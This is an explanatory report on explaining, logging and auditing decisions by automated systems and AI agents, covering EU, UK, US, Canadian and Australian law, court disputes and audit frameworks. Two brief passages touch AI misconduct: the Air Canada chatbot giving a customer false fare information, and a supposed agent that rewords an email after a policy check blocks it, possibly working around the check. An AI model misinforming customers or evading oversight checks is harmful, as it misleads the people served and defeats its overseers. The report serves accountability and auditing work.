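Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of an Annex III system, so it also covers cases where an employee reads the output and makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the affected person can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply to AI in critical infrastructure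 or where other EU law already grants the same right.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right would apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act after that. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not yet apply to Annex III. Article 111 also exempts operators of older systems from "this Regulation" as a whole, not just from Chapter III, and every system in use today counts as older under the new dates. A customer could argue that lawmakers postponed Chapter III but not Article 86, so they must have meant Article 86 to have some effect. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a deployer would be unwise to assume either that the duty is in force or that it is not.

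American credit law is more explicit about what counts as a reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. The lender must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

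The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, not merely justify the decision. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the applicant can dispute a wrong fact more easily than the weight the lender gave it.

### Logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. The list does not include answering a customer's challenge, although a good log might help with that too.

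The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act sets no such list for credit-scoring agents. A provider could record every error and unusual output but leave out the lending rule the agent applied, so a duty to log does not by itself ensure that the logs contain enough information to settle a claim about one decision.

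Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the other documents that financial services law requires. Customers may have much longer than six months to sue. In Germany, they ordinarily have three years to bring a contract claim. However, keeping every log for years is also a problem, because the GDPR limits how long an organisation may hold personal data, and an agent's logs contain a great deal of it. Deployers could address both problems by keeping a small file on each decision for as long as someone can challenge it and deleting the remaining logs earlier.

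Two technical standards should eventually give providers more detail on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities and a shared way of organising information about events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and is meant to support the AI Act directly. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should include about logs. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has formally recognised it, systems that conform to it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

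*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment on a draft. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the expected publication date for the European version, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin. An organisation that buys an agent now therefore can't ask for a certificate of conformity with an adopted European logging standard and has to specify the log contents itself.

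### Human oversight

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

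These articles describe what overseers must be able to do, but they do not require a record of what an overseer did in a particular case, except in remote biometric identification, where the log must name the people who verified a match. A lender could train its staff well, give them power to overrule the agent, and still be unable to show that anyone read the application behind a customer's complaint.

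Human involvement also determines whether some rules apply. Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, an organisation might add a reviewer to avoid it. The UK has tried to make this harder with a new Article 22A in the UK GDPR, its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

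Suppose a claims handler at the insurer approves 300 of the agent's refusals in a four-hour shift. That allows an average of 48 seconds for each, which may be enough to check two dates but not to read a hospital letter. The insurer would need to show what the handler saw and what they could change, and recording the handler's job title on the file would not establish either.

The EU's GDPR bans solely automated significant decisions, with some exceptions, while the UK generally permits them if safeguards are in place. The UK sets stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. If the laptop agent read the customer's hospital letter to judge the excuse for reporting late, the insurer would need the customer's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. A simple date check could therefore be lawful without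 a human reviewer, but a refusal that considered the customer's illness might not be.

### A route of appeal

Where an automated decision is permitted on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person affected the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires similar safeguards and adds a duty to provide information about the decision. Neither provision specifies what the human reviewer must examine. An insurer could appear to comply by having an employee rerun the agent and confirm its answer, but that would hardly give the person a chance to contest the decision.

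The AI Act provides much less. Article 85, which the Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* page reproduces, lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The authority takes complaints into account in its supervision, but Article 85 does not oblige it to reopen the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several member states had still not appointed the authorities they needed, so some countries may not yet have one to receive the complaint.

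These laws give less protection to people whose cases a human reviewed. Suppose a bank employee meaningfully considers a credit score produced by an agent before refusing a loan. The decision is not solely automated, so the applicant has no right to contest it under Article 22. Article 86 may entitle the applicant to an explanation, but it gives no right to a fresh decision. The applicant would need another route, such as a consumer ombudsman, discrimination law or the bank's own complaints procedure.

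### Duties to financial supervisors

Banks and insurers also answer to supervisors, who are concerned with how an institution controls its models as a group. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, SR 11-7, that called for independent validation, documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow, and "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people with enough influence to bring about changes. It also called for banks to validate their use of models bought from vendors. Agencies can revise guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check which version applied on the date of a disputed decision and whether it covered agents.

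*Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets broader expectations and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks, life insurers, property insurers, and trust and loan companies. OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes it as a framework of principles that applies to all types of models and does not prohibit any particular technique. Institutions have to identify their models and rate the risk of each.

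A Canadian insurer would therefore have to include the laptop agent in its risk management, although the same agent is probably not on the EU's high-risk list. But the insurer owes its duties under E-23 to the supervisor, and E-23 does not give the customer a right to reasons for a decision.

### When a vendor holds the evidence

The organisation that owes an explanation often does not hold the evidence for it. Suppose the insurer bought its agent from a software company, which runs the agent's software on its own servers and sends each claim to a third company's model. The insurer has the claim file and the refusal letter. The software company has the agent's instructions and the log of the run, and perhaps only the model company knows exactly which version of its model responded. But the customer's rights are against the insurer, which may have a month to get the information it needs from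 the other two.

The AI Act's duties to keep logs for high-risk systems do not solve this. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows the same limit on the provider's duty. If a model company holds part of the log, these two articles may not require anyone to keep that part.

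The Act requires a company that supplies a model or tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. However, the duty benefits the provider, not the deployer, who must explain the decision. The deployer receives instructions for use, which should describe how to collect and interpret the logs where relevant, but the Act gives the deployer no express right to the vendor's file on a particular decision.

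A deployer can become the provider, for example by adapting a general-purpose agent to score loan applicants. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a restriction would take on a provider's full duties without a right to that help.

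The GDPR gives the insurer somewhat more leverage. If a vendor handles personal data only on the insurer's instructions, it is a processor, and their contract must require it to help the insurer answer customers' requests as far as possible. The contract must also let the insurer audit the vendor. A vendor that uses the data for its own purposes may be a controller for that use, which these contractual duties would not cover. An agent may pass data through several companies in one run, which can make it hard to tell which role each company has.

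The ICO included this problem in a call for evidence on agents that closed on 20 November 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the call's six themes included security, logging and who counts as the controller. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the questions also covered identifiers for agents and tamper-evident logs, which reveal later alterations. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO's *Next steps* describes as in development. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still described its guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

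Existing data protection duties apply to agents, so organisations should not wait for the missing code before complying. "Autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance," the ICO's Richard Nevinson said in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

Regulators can sometimes obtain evidence that a deployer cannot. The 2026 amendment allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its supervision to explain their AI systems and retain relevant data. The Office supervises systems including those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Deployers can't issue these orders, and an order to retain data can only preserve what still exists.

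For now, most deployers have to secure the evidence through their contracts. Canadian financial institutions have a particular reason to do so. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) explains that E-23 applies to the models they buy as well as their own. In *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions*, the lawyer Barry Sookman expects the guideline to complicate vendor contracts that are already complex. For the laptop agent, useful terms would require the vendor to give the insurer each run's log, the model version and notice of any update, by a deadline that lets the insurer answer a customer within the month. A small insurer may not get those terms from a large model supplier, but it could log what it sends to the agent and what comes back. This would preserve the two dates and the result even if the vendor kept nothing.

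## Court and inquiry records of challenged decisions

Most people who lose out from an automated decision never go to court. When somebody does, the organisation has to produce its evidence, and the public can sometimes see how little there is. The five disputes below come from Austria, the United States, Canada and Australia. None of them clearly involves an AI agent, but the organisations faced much the same questions as a customer might ask about the stolen laptop.

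### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It based the refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain the logic behind the assessment.

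The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, although its assessment had led the phone operator to turn her down. The company argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. An Austrian federal court ruled against it in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had already disclosed enough. CK went to court again.

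The Vienna court hearing this second case appointed an expert, who listed the least that the company should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated using the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With this information, CK could have recalculated her own score and checked whether the company had treated her like everyone else.

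The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges required less mathematical detail than the expert had asked for. They held that "meaningful information about the logic involved" means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used, even if the system is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result.

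The words "actually applied" call for a faithful explanation, since a justification written afterwards would not describe what the company did. The Court of Justice therefore required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the profile that led to the refusal. However, a short explanation is harder to check than a formula. CK can use her separate right of access to find errors in her data, but she would have to rely on a court or regulator to find out whether the explanation was true.

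A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the judges ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance. An organisation that uses a vendor's agent therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to show its secrets at least to a judge.

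The Court of Justice did not decide whether CK was creditworthy or should have received the contract, because it interprets EU law and leaves such questions to national courts. It ruled more than five years after CK's first victory.

### Workday and its customers' hiring decisions

Dun & Bradstreet had to explain a refusal that another company had issued. In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* raises the larger question of whether a vendor is liable for such a refusal. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. The dispute now covers three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a CV with a job posting; Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters.

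Mobley's main theory is that Workday is the employers' agent in the legal sense, a company that acts on their behalf. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found this plausible because employers may have delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation was a major factor in the ruling. However, courts assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court has not found that Workday rejected anybody.

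On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that under this law an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. Mobley and the other plaintiffs therefore do not have to prove that each employer broke the law. Lin struck out a separate theory that Workday is liable as an employer for using the same tools to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

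The claims about age have gone furthest. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants over 40 to join, and more than 15,000 did. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported that Lin saw the central issue as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older applicants, meaning that it puts them at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Workday replied that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive noted that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the age claims could fail without any ruling on how the tools work.

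Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up the group of 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a small news site's summary of the filings, quotes Workday's argument that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. Each customer decides whether to turn on the features. The plaintiffs also describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

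Workday may be right about most of these people. But the evidence is thin partly because of who holds the records. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, declined to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. A party to an American lawsuit must produce only what it possesses or controls, and CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) cites the clause in Workday's standard contract that gives customers ownership of their content. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some of the employers that received demands for the data told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The data the plaintiffs did obtain contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age.

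An applicant in this position can't find out whether a system made the decision and, if so, which one, though that is the first question in any challenge. An employer could answer it with one line in each applicant's file stating which features were switched on that day and what score they gave.

### What a privileged test is worth

Workday has tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results. In the same May order, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege covers all three. This privilege keeps communications between clients and lawyers confidential when they are made for the purpose of legal advice.

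The plaintiffs argued that privilege covers communications but not facts, and that test code is engineering work. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, gives the fullest account of why they lost. Workday's lawyers had chosen which data to test, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had never submitted the results to a regulator. Raw data would not have been privileged, but a lawyer's choices about which data to compile and how to analyse it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Lin upheld the order on 24 June.

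Beeler also rejected arguments that Workday had given up its privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by allegedly failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing some test data to an outside auditor. Maatman and colleagues explain that mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests existed was not enough to lose the privilege.

Other courts have been less protective where lawyers were less involved. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the order with two New York decisions. In one, a criminal defendant could not claim privilege over 31 documents he had made with the chatbot Claude. In the other, the court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document, despite a claim that it reflected requests for legal advice.

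A privileged test can still help a company find and correct a bias, and the company may test more thoroughly if it knows that nobody can use the results against it. But the test is almost useless as a defence while it stays secret. To persuade a court that its tools are fair, Workday would have to rely on the results, and Houston Harbaugh warns that a defendant who does this risks losing the privilege over the underlying data. Outsiders learn only that a test took place, and a company could publish the same fact sheet whether the result was good or bad.

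Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to run two kinds of test, one for their lawyers and one for regulators. This is sensible legal advice, but it lets a company learn in private where its tool performs badly before designing the test that others will see. An auditor who receives a favourable bias test should ask whether the company ran others. Having no test to show is also risky. CDF Labor Law warns that if an employer has not kept data on the effects of its hiring process, a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer that the effects were bad.

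Workday kept some material back, but Beeler ordered it to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring and the reports bear on what it knew about disparities.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Nine years earlier, a vendor's secrecy had worked against its customer. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The teachers' union and several teachers challenged the use of these scores in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

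The district could not produce the calculations behind the scores because SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not reveal it to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one person's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's score.

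In May 2017 the federal court allowed one of the teachers' claims to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public body to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job to which someone has a legal right, and a jury could find that the procedure was unfair if teachers had no way to check their scores. The judge dismissed another claim, that the scores were so unreliable that using them was irrational. He didn't find that any teacher's score was wrong. He also didn't think SAS should have to reveal its secrets, since the court could instead stop the district from using the scores against teachers. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to end teachers' contracts based on scores that remained unverified.

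A judge in Vienna may examine the vendor's trade secrets. In the Houston case, the vendor could keep its secrets, but the school district could lose the use of the product as a result. Private employers don't have the school district's constitutional duty to provide due process, so a job applicant scored by Workday's tools could not bring the Houston teachers' claim against a private company.

### An airline's chatbot

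After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The airline's bereavement page, which the reply linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

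Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and submitted a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. It relied on its contract terms but did not supply the relevant part. It also argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

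The tribunal held in February 2024 that an airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Evidence of thorough testing might have helped the airline show reasonable care, but the only useful record of the conversation came from the customer.

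### Debts that the law did not support

The largest of the five disputes concerned a rule that a computer applied correctly. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a system that became known as Robodebt to compare the income people had reported while on welfare benefits with the income in their tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly across the period.

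Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system would average the earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and count A$13,000 as unreported income, even though the person had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits. The government demanded repayment unless the person could find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years before.

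Deanna Amato challenged such a debt in the Federal Court after the government took her tax refund to pay it. The government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared that the debt was invalid because an average was not adequate evidence of what she had earned in any fortnight. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people.

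Two years later, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme established that officials had known of advice from government lawyers in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way did not fit the social security legislation. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification itself was unlawful. Evidence of what rule allowed the decision was missing.

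### When machine output is itself the evidence

A court may also have to decide whether to trust an AI agent's conclusion. For example, an insurer might offer as evidence its agent's finding that a customer's receipt was forged. In US federal courts, an expert witness who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires reliable methods. It is less clear what standard the agent's finding would have to meet if no expert presented it.

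*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), by the judge who chairs the committee, illustrates a gap in the evidence rules with a witness who presents the result of a facial recognition search but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such output to the standard for expert testimony. Whoever offers it would have to show that it helps the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the system applied reliably to the case.

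The committee published the proposal in August 2025. It heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Several objections came up:

- The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence. WLF (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that this would literally include a computer printout. Proskauer, a law firm, reports that trial lawyers feared for location data and surveillance footage, which courts now admit routinely.
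- Experts on complex AI systems are expensive, so the rule could favour the richer side.
- The US Justice Department considered the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers AI evidence.
- Critics feared that a rule for AI evidence without an expert would encourage parties to offer it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this".

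The first objection was a good one, and the committee largely accepted it. Its revised draft of May 2026 refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, though the definition it borrows from a 2020 statute could still include a fairly simple scoring formula. The complaint about cost is harder to answer, because the revised draft ordinarily requires an expert. The Justice Department's view seems weaker, since Rule 702 is written for witnesses and a party doesn't have to call one. Supporters, including the American College of Trial Lawyers, argued that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

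Under the notes to the revised draft, judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. They would usually be expected to find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. But an expert could overcome this, and help get the system's conclusion admitted, by describing how the developer trained the system and citing studies that show a low error rate.

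In May 2026 the advisory committee on evidence rules decided not to put the revised draft of Rule 707 out for comment yet, and to consult technology experts about it in the autumn. It scheduled a meeting in Boston for 15 October, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that campaigns on court rules, describes an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. LCJ wanted the committee to consider whether a party can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 has no legal force, and organisations should not plan on its adoption.

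### What the disputes have in common

Each organisation had trouble with at least one of the questions that a challenger asks.

| Dispute | Question without a good answer | What the organisation relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Why? | "Equal weighting" and trade secrecy |
| Workday | Which system decided, if any? | A lack of evidence that its tools scored most of the group |
| Houston | Why, and how can someone correct it? | Scores that it had not checked |
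| Air Canada | By whose authority? | The argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself |
| Robodebt | Under what rule? | An average that did not prove the debt |

Overall accuracy did not decide any of the four disputes that have produced a ruling on the main issue. In Houston, the teachers' challenge to the reliability of the scores failed, but their complaint that they could not check the scores survived. *Mobley* may turn out differently because a disparate impact claim concerns rates across a group. A test on thousands of applications would therefore be some of the best evidence either side could have, if it were not secret.

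In three of the disputes, the organisation that dealt directly with the person did not hold the evidence behind the decision. The phone operator had a credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet, the Houston district had scores from SAS, and many employers had whatever Workday's software showed them. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain its assessment, but SAS did not have to explain its scores, and Workday's duties are still undecided. A company that buys an agent can't safely assume that a court will make the vendor supply the missing evidence.

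The people affected also needed their own records. Moffatt had a screenshot, and Australians who could find old payslips could disprove their debts. Personal records are a poor substitute for records kept by the organisation, because people don't know in advance which conversation they will need to prove, and an applicant whom a tool ranks low may never see anything to save.

### Why so few disputes reach a judgment

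These cases do not show how often organisations fail to answer a challenge. An insurer with a complete file can usually persuade a customer to drop a weak complaint, or correct its own mistake without going to court, so the disputes that remain probably involve worse records than usual. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because an organisation that expects to lose can pay to avoid a ruling. Before Amato's case, Madeleine Masterton sued over a Robodebt demand, and the government reduced her debt to zero and then argued that there was nothing left to decide. Members of a review tribunal had been ruling against such debts since 2017, but the government did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish those decisions. A count of published judgments in early 2019 would therefore have shown no legal problem with the scheme.

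Most of the systems were also simpler than today's agents. Robodebt divided one number by another, so anyone with the same figures could repeat the calculation, which may not be possible with an agent's decision. Courts and tribunals have so far made very few rulings on decisions by agents built on language models. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of software its chatbot was, and the two New York decisions on privilege concern documents that people made with language models, not decisions that the models made about anyone.

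Even a final ruling may leave the technical facts unsettled, because judges decide only what the legal question requires. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not need to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and nobody established the reason. A public inquiry can investigate further. The Robodebt commission uncovered the legal advice of 2014 because it could compel officials to hand over documents and testify. But governments set up such inquiries only after exceptional failures, and this one reported almost four years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

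## Which records can settle a claim about an agent

Most of the organisations in those disputes found out what evidence they lacked only after someone challenged them. An organisation can instead work out beforehand which records would settle a question about its agent, and which questions no record can settle. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers do this formally. Nian and colleagues analyse what an auditor needs to judge a single action, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends the method to claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email".

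### Five conditions for judging one action

Nian and colleagues start from five things an auditor should be able to report: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each one depends on a different property of the records.

| Condition | Auditor's question | What it would take for the laptop refusal |
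|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The tool call that refused the claim, with the claim number and both dates |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals before the refusal |
| Checkable policy | Did the action comply? | Every fact that the 30-day rule depends on |
| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from the component that made the call back to the person who set the task |
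| Intact evidence | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

A log can list every action an agent took and still lack the detail needed to settle a claim about it. If the log shows that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, nobody can reconstruct what the agent learned. The paper therefore uses separate measures for how many relevant actions appear in the record and how much of the necessary detail is recorded for each.

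The events before an action can change its meaning. Suppose an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final email, the approval looks routine, and an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a mistake or worked around the check. Nian and colleagues leave a related problem open. When a log contains no approval, it could mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. They suggest that logs may need explicit marks where each phase of a run begins and ends.

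Evidence also has to be protected from the time it is recorded. Signing a log today protects it against later changes but cannot show that nobody altered it last week.

The paper treats the five conditions separately because each can fail while the other four hold. It contains no formal proof that five are enough and no guidance on how well an organisation should score on each.

### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

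The paper's main formal result concerns structural policies, which a computer can check against recorded facts. One such policy is that a manager must approve every refusal of a claim above £1,000 before the customer hears of it. To check it, an auditor needs the size of the claim, the approval, and the times of the approval and the refusal letter. The result may be that the insurer complied, that it violated the policy, or that the question is undecidable because the records are insufficient.

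Suppose the insurer's log has no field for the size of a claim. Even with 200 entries for each of 50,000 claims, the auditor couldn't tell whether an unapproved refusal broke the rule. The verdict requires certain facts, and if every relevant entry lacks one of them, adding more entries of the same kind won't supply it.

This proof treats every fact on the list as necessary in every case, which is too strict. For example, a refusal that a manager approved in time complied with the policy whatever the claim was worth. The result holds for facts that the verdict depends on. Nian and colleagues call it "not a deep result", but it gives an organisation a simple test. Before launching an agent, the organisation can list the facts needed to check each policy and look for each one in the log format. Adding a missing field takes little work at that stage, but nobody can add it to old logs later.

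### Making a claim auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the example of a firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or where the evidence is. Article 12 of the AI Act requires logging but doesn't name the records that would settle such a claim.

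The paper calls a claim auditable when it specifies four elements before anyone reaches a verdict, and when an auditor can obtain the records.

| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment |
| Actions and period | Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
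| Records and their writers | The agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | What the records must show for each possible verdict |

The authorisation server issues permissions, known as grants. Every outgoing email must pass through the mail gateway, which also calculates a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Both systems are second writers, meaning they sit outside the agent and its harness and keep their own records of the same emails.

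The rewritten claim is weaker than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and a person may have approved a whole batch of documents at once, because one grant can list several for the same recipient. A buyer who reads the original in a brochure would probably not expect either limit. Fixing the decision rule early also prevents the firm from choosing a definition of "approval" to fit the evidence.

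The paper allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy:

- supported, if the evidence shows that the records include every action the claim covers and that each one complied;
- contradicted, if the records establish that at least one of those actions violated the policy;
- undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor then names the missing record.

### The email claim in five states of evidence

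The paper examines the March claim under five states of evidence, labelled A to E. Its records are invented for teaching, and no agent sent the emails.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the firm configured an approval step and that the agent can email any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. It does not show which emails the agent sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

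State B adds records for one email. The authorisation server shows that a user named Alvarez approved a grant at 10:02:11 for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway delivered the email to that recipient at 10:02:15, and the attachment's hash matches. The agent's log contains the same grant. This email met the policy, but the claim about March still depends on all the other emails.

State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under Alvarez's account but does not identify a grant. The gateway's records show that the email was delivered. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have approved the email, and it contains no grant that covers it. The email therefore violated the policy, which contradicts the March claim.

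In State D, another email also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have contained an approval, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

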